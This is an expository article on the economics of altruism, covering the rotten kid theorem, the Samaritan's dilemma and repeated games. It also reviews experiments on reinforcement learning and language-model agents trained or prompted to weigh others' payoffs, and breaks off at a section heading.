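$$\text{parent's consumption} = \frac{M}{1+a}, \qquad \text{kid's consumption} = \frac{aM}{1+a}$$

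| Parent's weight | Does the kid do the chore? | Gift | Parent's consumption | Kid's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | No | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Yes | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Once the parent's weight exceeds $2/13$ (about 0.15), the kid gets more by doing the chore and sharing an income of 15 than by keeping its own 2. The parent's consumption jumps from 10 to almost 13, then falls as the weight rises and the parent gives more away. Above a weight of $1/2$, the parent consumes less than if it were selfish. As in the quadratic game, the gain depends on the kid knowing the parent's weight.

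The parent also has to give last. If it gives first, the kid takes the money and skips the chore. A parent with a weight of $1/2$ then gives 2 and keeps only 8.

Bergstrom warns that the theorem fails once a model makes "slight concessions toward realism". For example, a kid who also values leisure may work too little to attract a bigger gift. With several kids, one may reduce the family's income if this makes it cheaper for the parent to help that kid than a sibling.

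### The Samaritan's dilemma

James Buchanan described the opposite problem in 1975. In his Samaritan's dilemma, a selfish agent does too little for itself because it expects an altruist to rescue it. In *Altruism and Time Consistency* (1988), Lindbeck and Weibull study how people exploit each other's concern this way over time.

Suppose a saver has 12 units now and no income later, while a donor receives 12 later. The saver's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of its consumption in the two periods, and the donor's is the logarithm of what it keeps. Without help, the saver saves 6 and consumes 6 in each period. A donor that puts a weight of $1/2$ on the saver's payoff considers this outcome ideal and would prefer to give nothing.

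If the saver arrives in the second period with nothing, however, the same donor will give it 4 units. The saver therefore consumes all 12 of its units in the first period and only the gift in the second. Its payoff rises from $\ln 36$ to $\ln 48$, while the donor keeps 8 units instead of 12.

Both would do better if the donor could promise a gift of 2 and refuse to give more. The saver would then consume 7 in each period, for a payoff of $\ln 49$, and the donor would keep 10.

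Unlike the parent, the donor never gains from a higher weight. It keeps 12 if its weight is below $1/3$, because the saver then prefers to save for itself, and $12/(1+a)$ if its weight is above $1/3$. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory saving as a remedy. At a weight of $1/2$, forcing the saver to save 6 would restore the outcome the donor prefers.

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism often invites exploitation, and that an altruist may distort its choices to prevent this. Suppose the donor starts with 24 to spread over both periods, and the saver sees how much the donor spends in the first period before choosing how much to save. The donor would like to spend 12 in each period and give nothing. But if it keeps 12 for later, the saver will save nothing.

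A donor with a weight of $1/2$ does best to spend about 15.2 immediately, leaving just under 8.8. It would then give so little that the saver prefers to save 6. The saver is no better off than with a selfish donor, and the donor is worse off than if it were selfish, because it has to spend too much too early.

### Moving first or last

In *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, Dijkstra (2007) works out when each order of moves lets an altruist reach its preferred outcome, whatever its degree of concern for others. The result assumes that limits on the size of gifts don't bind.

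- Moving first works if and only if, at that outcome, the selfish agent's action has no net effect on anyone else.
- Moving last works if and only if the selfish agent can't change the price of its own payoff, meaning what the altruist must give up to raise that payoff by one unit.

The kid's chore raises the parent's income, so the parent can't get its preferred outcome by giving first. It can by giving last, because the parent always gives up one unit for each extra unit the kid consumes.

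For any fixed gift, the saver's choice affects only the saver, so a donor that commits to a gift in advance gets its preferred outcome. If the donor waits until the saver has chosen, the saver can get a larger gift by saving less, because each unit of the gift is worth more to someone who has little.

Dijkstra applies the same reasoning to a government that wants to maximise social welfare. The government has to commit to a policy before people act if the conditions of the Samaritan's dilemma hold, but it can wait and respond if those of the rotten kid theorem hold.

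### Gifts in both directions

When either agent may need help, altruism also gives each a reason to work harder. *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) studies two siblings who each choose how hard to work. More effort makes a high income more likely, and a sibling with a high income can give some of it to one with a low income.

If one sibling becomes more altruistic, that sibling works harder to be able to help, and the other works less because they expect help. The table applies the model's formulas to an example with logarithmic payoffs, in which a low income is 30% of a high one. It expresses changes in material payoff as equivalent percentage changes in consumption.

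| Siblings' weights | Chances of a high income | Change in material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 58%, 58% | – |
| 0.5 and 0 | 59%, 49% | −4%, +10% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 53%, 53% | +5%, +5% |
| 1 and 1 | 57%, 57% | +9%, +9% |

A sibling that alone becomes more altruistic is worse off, because the other sibling works less and gives nothing back. When both raise their altruism weights to 0.5, they also work less, but they gain because sharing protects each of them against a low income. Alger and Weibull prove that, for siblings with equal weights, material payoffs are highest when both are fully altruistic.

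### Punishment in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* also argues that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. This matters in repeated games, where the threat of losing future cooperation can keep even selfish agents cooperating.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each values a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures their patience. Both use a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

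If both have altruism weight $a$, defecting against a cooperator changes an agent's blended objective in that round by

$$G = (T-R) - a(R-S)$$

From the next round on, the agent loses $L = (1+a)(R-P)$ per round. Cooperation is worthwhile if $G$ is no larger than the discounted value of these losses, $\delta L/(1-\delta)$, which gives

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{T-R-a(R-S)}{T-P-a(P-S)}$$

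A higher weight lowers $G$, because an altruist dislikes hurting its partner. It also raises $L$, because an altruist minds its partner's losses as well as its own. Cooperation therefore requires less patience.

But the agents must also be willing to carry out the threat, which they are only if $a$ is no higher than the one-shot threshold for cooperating with a defector, $(P-S)/(T-P)$. If $a$ is higher, an altruist would rather let its partner exploit it than punish it.

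*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) derives these conditions and gives two examples. In one, the payoffs are $T=10$, $R=8$, $P=4$ and $S=0$, and selfish agents need a patience of at least $1/3$ to sustain cooperation. The required patience falls to zero when each agent puts a weight of $1/4$ on the other's payoff, and the threat of punishment stays credible until that weight reaches $2/3$.

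With $R=6$ and $P=2$ instead, the threat stops being credible at a weight of $1/4$, but agents cooperate without a threat only once their weight reaches $2/3$. Between these weights, grim trigger can't sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are. Such a gap exists whenever greed ($T-R$) exceeds fear ($P-S$).

A different punishment closes the gap, though. At weights between $1/4$ and $2/3$, the one-shot game has an equilibrium in which one agent cooperates while the other defects. The agents can agree that anyone who defects will be the lone cooperator from then on. The victim is willing to carry out this punishment because it then gets 10 per round, while the original defector gets 0.

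| Both agents' weight | Patience needed with grim trigger | Patience needed if a defector must cooperate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Not credible |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | Not credible |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 0.20 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

If agents can choose between these punishments, more altruism makes cooperation steadily easier in this game. Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger. They write in their concluding remarks that altruism worsens the prospects for cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but their formula shows that it improves them as long as the threat is credible.

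A unilateral increase can be much more harmful. In the game with $R=6$ and $P=2$, two selfish agents with a patience of at least $1/2$ can each get 6 per round. If one agent's weight rises to $1/2$, it no longer prefers to defect against a defector. If the agents can only threaten to return to a one-shot equilibrium, its selfish partner now defects every round, and the altruist's payoff falls from 6 to 0. A very patient altruist could still punish for a few rounds if that would restore cooperation.

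Altruism can help an agent that is too impatient for others to trust. In the game with $R=8$ and $P=4$, suppose one agent has a patience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. If the impatient agent is selfish, it will break any agreement, so both defect and get 4 per round. If it instead gives the other agent's payoff a weight of $1/2$, it wants to cooperate with a cooperator and is still willing to punish a defector. Both agents can then get 8 per round.

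### When punishment becomes milder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of $P$, however much weight they put on each other's payoffs. In other games, altruists treat each other better even after cooperation breaks down, so they have less to lose by cheating.

Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a sharing game from Bernheim and Stark. Two agents each own one unit of a different good and decide how much of it to keep, up to 99%. Each agent's payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amounts of the two goods it ends up with, so each wants some of both. They do best by sharing equally. If one keeps more than half, the other can respond by playing the one-shot equilibrium in every later round.

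| Both agents' weight | Payoff from equal sharing | Payoff in the one-shot equilibrium | Patience needed for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Just below 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Raising both weights from 0 to $1/9$ increases the patience needed to sustain equal sharing by about a third (Alger and Weibull write 40%, but their formula gives a third). This hurts pairs with a patience between 0.25 and 0.33, whose payoff drops from 0.71 to 0.55 if they fall back on the one-shot equilibrium. Less patient pairs gain, because they couldn't sustain equal sharing anyway and now get 0.55 instead of 0.32. If both weights are exactly 1, neither agent has a reason to cheat.

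This example also limits agents to one kind of punishment, but the problem can remain when they use the harshest credible punishments. Povey (2018), in *The Limits to Altruism*, imagines islanders who finish bottles of beer one at a time. Each can walk to a bin or throw the bottle into someone else's garden, which can also serve as punishment. Altruists are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish. If the distance to the bin is uniformly distributed, a common altruism weight of about 0.42 keeps the island clean over the widest range of patience levels.

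Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, find a similar effect in a one-shot public goods game. After seeing everyone's contributions, people can pay to punish low contributors. They punish out of anger, not to change anyone's future behaviour, and altruism weakens their desire to punish.

Suppose ten people each choose an effort $e$ between 0 and 1 at a cost of $e^2/2$, and each unit of effort gives everyone 0.3. With a reciprocity parameter of 0.2, which measures how strongly people reward or resent others' contributions, selfish reciprocators contribute 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment. If everyone puts a weight of 0.08 on the average payoff of the others, a contribution of 0.3 is enough to avoid punishment. Each person's material payoff falls from 1.375 to 0.855, and contributions don't return to 0.5 until the weight reaches about 0.67.

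These weights apply to an average, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the other examples. With nine other people, 0.08 corresponds to an altruism weight of only about 0.009, so very slight concern can cause a large loss in this model. The loss depends on people punishing out of anger. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that altruism might strengthen punishment if people punished to make free riders contribute more, or if they got angrier on behalf of those whom free riders harm.

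### Altruists and moralists

Alger and Weibull compare altruists with the moral agents described earlier, who put some weight on what they would get if others acted as they do. In a simple public goods game without punishment, the two behave identically. Each player's payoff is the square root of total contributions minus the square of its own contribution. With four players, raising everyone's weight from 0 to $1/2$ increases each contribution from 0.25 to 0.46 and each payoff from 0.94 to 1.15.

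Moralists can also have trouble punishing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with $R=6$ and $P=2$, Alger and Weibull's conditions imply that grim trigger fails for moral weights between $1/3$ and $1/2$. This range is narrower than the one for altruists. In the sharing game, moralists need slightly more patience than altruists with the same weight.

The two kinds of agent differ most when a group is stuck with an inferior convention. Suppose each player chooses convention A or B. Each A player gets 4 for every other A player, and each B player gets 1 for every other B player. If everyone uses B, an altruist won't switch alone, however much weight it gives to others, because switching would hurt itself and everyone else. A moralist also considers what would happen if the others switched too, and will switch alone if its moral weight exceeds $1/4$.

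A selfish player switches to A once more than a fifth of the others have. If slightly more than 20% of a large population are moral enough to switch alone, everyone eventually adopts A, even if the rest are entirely selfish. But in a group of more than six, a single moralist among selfish players can remain the only one using A. The moralist then gets nothing, and each of the others gets 1 less than if the moralist had stayed with B.

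## Reinforcement learning agents trained on blended rewards

The agents in the previous sections know the game and work out their best responses. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error, gradually doing more of whatever earned it higher numerical rewards. The altruism weight is a number in the reward, which researchers can set as they like. It's less clear whether the results about equilibria apply to these agents, because training doesn't always end at an equilibrium.

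### How training works

Researchers usually test these agents in simple video games called sequential social dilemmas, where cooperation takes many steps. Most of the experiments use versions of two games:

- In Clean Up, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and pollution builds up unless someone cleans it. Cleaning earns nothing.
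- In Harvest, an agent also gets 1 per apple. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.

An agent's policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and gives a probability for each action. After each batch of play, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and the rest less likely. Rewards count over the whole episode, so a partially altruistic agent $i$ learns to maximise the expected value of

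$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_{i,t} + a \sum_{j \neq i} r_{j,t} \Big)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's own reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A selfish agent gains from cleaning the river only through the apples it later picks, while an altruist also gains from the apples others pick.

In 2018 Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents in Stag Hunts on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards. In 2020 McKee and colleagues borrowed social value orientation, a measure from psychology. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes it as an angle that sets the balance between an agent's own outcome and the others' average. At 0 degrees the agent is selfish, and at 45 degrees it weights the two equally, which means $a = 1$ for two agents but $a = 1/4$ for five.

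Training tests a policy much less thoroughly than a Nash equilibrium requires. It compares the current policy with slightly different ones, using only actions the agent has tried, while the other agents are also changing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that their algorithms converge to any kind of equilibrium.

Willis and colleagues found a clear case in which agents failed to learn an equilibrium. In a game called Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives a reward of 2, split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A selfish agent would gain by switching to green mushrooms even if the others kept their strategies, because they would then find and eat more green ones. But that benefit arrives many steps later, and agents that started training in a full group almost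 never discovered it and kept eating red mushrooms.

### Selfishness level and self-interest level

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, expressed in terms of the altruism weight $a$, is the smallest weight at which an outcome with the highest total payoff becomes an equilibrium. Agents may still not reach that outcome, because worse equilibria may remain.

Escape Room, one of the games that Mohamed and colleagues use, has a very low selfishness level and a bad equilibrium that no amount of altruism removes. At each step, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and each agent at the door gets 10. In the best outcome, three agents pull and two leave, for a total reward of 17.

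In a single step, if one of the three pullers stops, it gains 1 and the two agents at the door lose 20 between them, so the best outcome is an equilibrium when $a$ is at least $1/20$. But if nobody is pulling, an agent that starts pulling loses 1 and helps no one, so "nobody pulls" is an equilibrium at every weight, even for full altruists.

Learners may also need much more altruism than the selfishness level suggests. Early in training, when an agent's four partners are still choosing at random, its pull is decisive about 30% of the time. When it is, one other agent is at the door on average. Pulling beats staying put only if $a$ is above 0.34, and beats waiting at the door only if $a$ is above 0.71.

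Willis and colleagues use the self-interest level, a stricter measure than the selfishness level. It's the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, the selfishness level is the lower of the two thresholds for cooperating, $a = 1/3$, and the self-interest level corresponds to the higher one, $a = 1$.

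Cooperation can also come in degrees. In an example adapted from Willis and colleagues, four players each have 1 unit of money and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund triples the first half-unit from each player, doubles anything beyond that and divides the result equally. Contributing one more unit costs a player 1 and gives each of the four $k/4$, where $k$ is 3 or 2. It's worthwhile if

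$$\frac{k}{4} + 3a\,\frac{k}{4} > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{4-k}{3k}$$

Players contribute nothing below $a = 1/9$, half their money between $1/9$ and $1/3$, and all of it above $1/3$. Their payoffs rise from 1 to 2 at the first threshold and to 2.5 at the second. The self-interest level corresponds to the second threshold, so agents that fall short of it may already get most of the benefit.

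### Estimating the level from learned behaviour

Nobody can calculate the self-interest level of a game as complicated as Clean Up, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents in seven-agent versions of Clean Up and Harvest. Selfish agents first learn to play alone, and the researchers then add more selfish agents one at a time. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept their apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and total reward collapsed.

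Starting from these selfish policies, Willis and colleagues raised all agents' altruism weights together from 0.05 to 1, in nine stages of 18 million steps each. They chose a selfish start because if agents move away from it, probably no selfish equilibrium remains. The estimated altruism level is the lowest weight at which total reward isn't statistically worse than the best average at any weight.

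The table shows the average total reward over five training runs for weights near the estimated levels, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Everyone's altruism weight | Share of own reward kept | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
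| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In Harvest, the estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33, so the altruism weight agents need is between $1/3$ and 0.4. In Clean Up, the estimated level is between 0.25 and 0.29, so the weight they need is between 0.4 and 0.5.

I'd treat the difference between the two games as tentative. In Clean Up, the result at $a = 0.4$ counts as worse only because Willis and colleagues use a significance threshold of 10%. At the more common 5%, both games would have the same estimate. The higher weights also came later in training, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra training. Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more runs might change the results slightly.

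They then trained new groups of agents that had only ever played alone. These groups didn't learn to cooperate when selfish, but they did at the estimated level of altruism and, more slowly, at a slightly lower level. At that lower level, agents that began in a selfish equilibrium did not fully recover. The starting point therefore seems to matter near the threshold, as it would if a good and a bad equilibrium existed at the same level of altruism.

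In Externality Mushrooms, raising the weight slightly lowered the total reward. Willis and colleagues conclude that the game isn't a social dilemma, because the total reward is highest when one agent uses the less cooperative policy.

### When more altruism gives worse results

In theory, the best outcome is always an equilibrium at a weight of 1, but in these experiments agents trained with that weight often did worse than agents trained with a lower one.

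Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up with several weights. Their agents add the logarithms of everyone's expected rewards, which favours equal outcomes. Groups with a weight of 0.7 collected the most apples. Those with a weight of 0.2 collected fewer, and those with a weight of 1 collected the fewest and shared them least equally. With a second, less stable training algorithm, the best weight was 0.5. Xu and colleagues do not report how many independent runs they made, and training lasted only 300,000 steps, so the exact ranking of the weights may not be reliable.

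At $a = 1$, agents trained on the plain sum of everyone's rewards collected about 40 apples per episode, while those trained on the sum of logarithms collected about 120. The first group was trained to maximise total apples, so the second group's higher total shows that the first hadn't found the best equilibrium of its own objective. Only two of the first group's seven agents had learned to harvest.

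The likely cause is the credit assignment problem. With seven agents and a weight of 1, most of an agent's reward comes from other agents' apples, which often have nothing to do with what it just did, so it is hard to tell which of its own actions helped. A lower weight makes the agent's own successes stand out. Willis and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their runs that started from single-player policies, where the estimated self-interest level gave better results than a full team reward in both games.

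Their Harvest agents show that learners can end up far from the best outcome. Seven full altruists earned less in total than one agent playing alone, so they would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried an even wider range of weights in a two-agent Clean Up, with ten runs per setting. Their agents also value equal outcomes. When the two agents' rewards are equal, the weights correspond to altruism weights from about $1/9$ to 9. More altruistic pairs cleaned more across the whole range. But at the top of the range, where agents care far more about their partner than themselves, both the cleaning and the rewards were split very unequally.

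Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, also found that an intermediate balance worked best in Harvest. Their algorithm computes one update that would raise an agent's own reward and another that would raise the group's average, and combines them when they don't conflict. Putting 70% to 80% of the weight on the group's average gave the best results. With four agents, the same mixture of rewards would mean an altruism weight of about 0.37 to 0.5. That's close to the estimates of Willis and colleagues, but this may be a coincidence, since the algorithm does something different when the two updates conflict.

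### Who gets the reward

Some agents can lose reward even when the total rises. The table compares average rewards per episode for selfish agents and for agents that all care about one another. In the first three rows, each agent adds a multiple of the others' average running total to its own reward. These multiples don't convert neatly to $a$, because a running total counts the same apple at many later steps. In the last row, $a$ is exactly 1.

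| Study and game | Total if selfish | Total if altruistic | Poorest agent if selfish | Poorest agent if altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, Escape Room, 5 agents | −0.3 | 17 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Same study, Clean Up, 5 agents | 248 | 1,530 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Same study, Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | 657 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Wei and colleagues, Clean Up, 2 agents | 120 | 180 | about 20 | about 5 |

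In every row, the total rises and the poorest agent gets less. (I calculated the last two figures for the poorest agent from the total and a measure of equality.) This pattern resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma in which moderate altruism leaves one agent cooperating alone. In the five-agent Clean Up, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned.

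These results come from settings that Mohamed and colleagues chose because they gave a high total in earlier runs. When they instead chose settings by a measure that also rewards equality, the total in Clean Up was 1,159 and the poorest agent still got only 3.3.

A cleaner's position also depends on whether the blended reward is a real payment. Willis and colleagues describe the blending as a contract in which agents exchange fixed shares of their rewards. One of their agents only cleaned and picked no apples, but it received part of what the others picked. If the blending had existed only in the agent's objective, it would have received nothing.

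Kim and Sycara report each agent's own reward, averaged over four runs. In one of their games, raising both agents' altruism together can reverse which one does well. A red and a green agent collect coins, and each coin gives a reward of 1 to the agent that takes it. Taking a coin of the other agent's colour also reduces the other agent's reward by 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green.

If both agents are selfish and equally quick, each takes half of all coins. The red agent then gains an average of 0.44 per coin that appears, and the green agent loses 0.44. If both are fully altruistic, each takes only its own colour, so the green agent gains 0.94 and the red agent 0.06. In training, too, the red agent did better when both learned from their own rewards, and the green agent did better when both learned from the group's.

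Altruistic agents don't have to leave anyone with nothing. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that can't see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses this model to estimate the others' rewards. When these estimates were part of each agent's reward, the group in Clean Up earned 1,512 but its poorest member again got 0. When the estimates instead adjusted how strongly each action was reinforced, the group earned 1,286 and the poorest agent got 83. When agents disliked unequal outcomes instead of simply valuing others' rewards, the group earned 1,353 and the poorest agent got 252.

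The second method doesn't maximise any fixed objective, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, so no equilibrium of a blended game describes what it should learn. For trained agents, the way the algorithm incorporates concern for others can matter as much as the weight it gives that concern.

### Do separate runs reach different outcomes?

If a game has several equilibria, training runs that differ only in their random starting points should sometimes end in different places. Several experiments show this:

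- Wei and colleagues ran their two-agent Clean Up ten times with the same preferences. Both agents cleaned in six runs, and only one did in the other four. In a harder version, where cleaning failed half the time, the split was nine to one.
- In Escape Room, agents using social value orientation averaged 14.9 over eight runs. That average, and the spread around it, are what one would get if seven runs reached the best total of 17 and one stayed at 0.
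- In Harvest at $a = 0.2$, the standard deviation across Willis and colleagues' five runs was larger than the average. Some groups had probably recovered from the selfish collapse while others hadn't. At 0.4 all five had recovered.

The Escape Room result matches the theory particularly well because both outcomes are equilibria of that game. In the other games, runs that end differently are weaker evidence of multiple equilibria, because a run might have reached a second equilibrium or might not have learned enough yet.

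One could tell these apart by freezing all but one of the trained agents and retraining the remaining one from scratch, perhaps with several starting points. If it can't improve its blended reward, the group is probably at or near an equilibrium. None of these experiments includes such a test.

Willis and colleagues come closest. They took one cooperative and one selfish policy from their trained agents and ran every mix of the two for 225 episodes. In Harvest, an agent always earned more for itself with the selfish policy, however many of the others cooperated. This confirms that the game is a social dilemma, but the comparison covers only two policies, so it can't show that either is a best response.

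It is even harder to say whether learning favours stable equilibria, because nobody has worked out the equilibria of Clean Up or Harvest, let alone which are stable. Under Milchtaich's theorem, a gradual common increase in altruism raises payoffs along a path of stable equilibria. Consistent with this, total reward in the experiments mostly rises at first as altruism increases, but it then levels off or falls, most clearly in Xu and colleagues' study. The later pattern doesn't refute the theorem, since learners can miss the best equilibrium for reasons unrelated to stability.

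### One agent that cares more than the others

Most of these experiments increase all agents' altruism together. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that in Stag Hunts, making just one learner care about its partners can make the good equilibrium more likely, which can raise that learner's own long-run payoff. This is what the theory predicts for Stag Hunts.

The closest evidence from Clean Up and Harvest comes from groups whose members care about different numbers of agents. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) connected agents in networks and trained each one to care fully about its neighbours and not at all about anyone else. They trained every group five times.

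In the star network, the hub has four neighbours to care about, while each outer agent has only the hub. In Clean Up, the hub spent all its effort on cleaning in every run and collected essentially no apples. In Harvest, it typically got about 3% of the group's reward, when an equal share would have been 20%. In most of the other networks, an agent with the most neighbours also earned the least.

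Being cared about had the opposite effect. When the other agents in the star cared only about the hub, the hub hardly cleaned and collected the most. In another setup, three agents cared about one another and two outsiders cared about nobody. At least one of the three became a full-time cleaner in every run, though not always the same one, and the outsiders picked apples without cleaning.

These comparisons don't show whether caring made the hub worse off. An agent can earn less than its partners but more than it would if it were selfish, as in Bester and Güth's game. The hub did earn slightly less than the average reward of about 3 in Gao and Ventresca's all-selfish Clean Up groups. But the outer agents had also changed from caring about nobody to caring about the hub, so the hub's own caring may not explain the difference.

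Gao and Ventresca's Harvest results also bear on whether altruists will punish. Agents in this game can fire a beam that reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In most networks, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours ended up among the two that fired most. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as agents giving up reward to protect their neighbours' apples from overharvesting. In the star network, the hub learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at each other to compete for apples, and the group earned less than in any other network. Altruism can therefore make an agent more willing to punish on others' behalf, as Hwang and Bowles suggested it might.

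For Clean Up, the theory mostly predicts that an agent would lose if it alone became more altruistic. Once the river is clean enough, more cleaning by one agent gives the others less reason to clean, so cleaning is a strategic substitute. But in Willis and colleagues' version, at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. At that threshold, one agent's cleaning makes another's more useful, and a committed cleaner might lead a selfish agent to clean too. None of the experiments tests this.

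A test of whether caring more about others helps the agent that cares would raise one agent's weight on others' rewards in steps while its partners stay selfish and keep learning. It would then compare the agent's own reward with what it earned at a weight of 0. The partners have to keep learning because any benefit comes from their response. Willis and colleagues mixed fixed policies, so their results capture only what the cooperator gives up. An agent also shouldn't expect the same benefit from strangers after training, since they would have had no chance to learn how it behaves.

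The experiment might need many runs. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up, total reward varied by nearly 10% between runs at the estimated level. If one agent's reward varied as much, detecting a 7% gain by the usual statistical standards would take about 30 runs at each weight. Detecting a gain of half a percent, roughly the largest possible in the quadratic game with $k = 0.5$, would take about 6,000. The studies that report their number of runs used between four and ten per setting.

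## Language-model agents trained to cooperate

Developers train a language model to predict text, then shape its behaviour with examples of good answers, feedback on its own answers and, in some cases, documents that explain the principles it should follow. This training may give the model some concern for others, but developers do not set the strength of that concern with a numerical altruism weight.

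Training examples alone may not determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different written specifications of how to behave. To apply the theory, one has to infer from a model's choices how much weight it puts on others' payoffs, and check that a single weight fits those choices.

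### How choices bound a weight

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a language model to divide 100 dollars between itself and another player. In one variant, the other player gets only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. An agent that maximises the blended objective gives money in this variant only if its weight $a$ on the other player's payoff is at least 4, since $0.25a$ must be at least 1.

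Experimenters can test for lower weights $a$ by multiplying each gift before the recipient gets it. If each dollar becomes three, giving is worthwhile when $a$ is above $1/3$, and if it becomes two, when $a$ is above $1/2$. A model that gives its money away when gifts triple but keeps it when they double has a weight between $1/3$ and $1/2$.

The objective also implies that an agent gives everything or nothing, except when $a$ is at the threshold. A model that splits 100 dollars evenly, with no multiplier, fits the objective only if $a$ is exactly 1. It may well be following a norm of equal shares instead.

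The Prisoner's Dilemma gives similar bounds if one player moves after seeing the other's choice, because the second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. In the earlier game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a model that cooperates with a cooperator must have a weight of at least $2/3$. If it defects when $T$ rises from 5 to 6, its weight is at most 1.

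In the original game, a model with a weight in that range should also cooperate after the other player defects, because cooperating with a defector requires a weight of only $1/4$. If the model defects instead, no altruism weight fits its choices. It is reciprocating, which the blended objective does not include.

Real choices are also noisy. A model may look only one round ahead, repeat its last move or choose at random, and any of these can be mistaken for selfishness or generosity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences and decision errors together. This method predicted choices in new scenarios better than estimating preferences while assuming that models play almost perfectly.

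### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took fifteen tests of one-off choices, such as how to divide money. It also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose rule was in the prompt. In the public goods game, contributing raises the pair's total earnings but costs the contributor. In the collective-risk game, contributions help prevent a loss, and in the common-pool game, players draw on a stock that they can exhaust.

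The researchers put weight $1-\theta$ on the model's own payoff and $\theta$ on the partner's, so the altruism weight is $a = \theta/(1-\theta)$. The table lists their estimates of $\theta$, with $a$ in brackets.

| Instruction to the model | One-off tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 (1) | close to 0 (0) |
| Value only your own payoff | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Value only your partner's payoff | 0.96 (23) | 0.93 (13) |

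Without instructions, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own in the tests, but hardly at all in any of the games. Their choices in the final round also earned them more than the tests predicted. Players have no later rounds to plan for at that point, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference between the tests and the games.

The partners still did fairly well in two of the games. A selfish player may contribute to prevent a loss to both players, and may take less from a common pool because crowding lowers its own returns. Cooperation in these games is therefore weak evidence of altruism.

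The models' dispositions did carry over from one game to another. Across the different instructions, estimates from one game generally tracked those from another about as closely as the instructions did, though less consistently for Muse. So in games, a model may have a fairly steady disposition that one-off tests fail to reveal. But Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each instruction, so rewording either might change the estimates.

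Moral framing and the choice of opponent can greatly affect how a language-model agent behaves. In the baseline games of *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 33% on a measure of moral behaviour and 68% on its own payoff. Both scores had standard deviations of 17 to 18 percentage points, which the paper attributes largely to differences between games, opponents and threats to the agent's survival.

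### Cooperation that helps nobody

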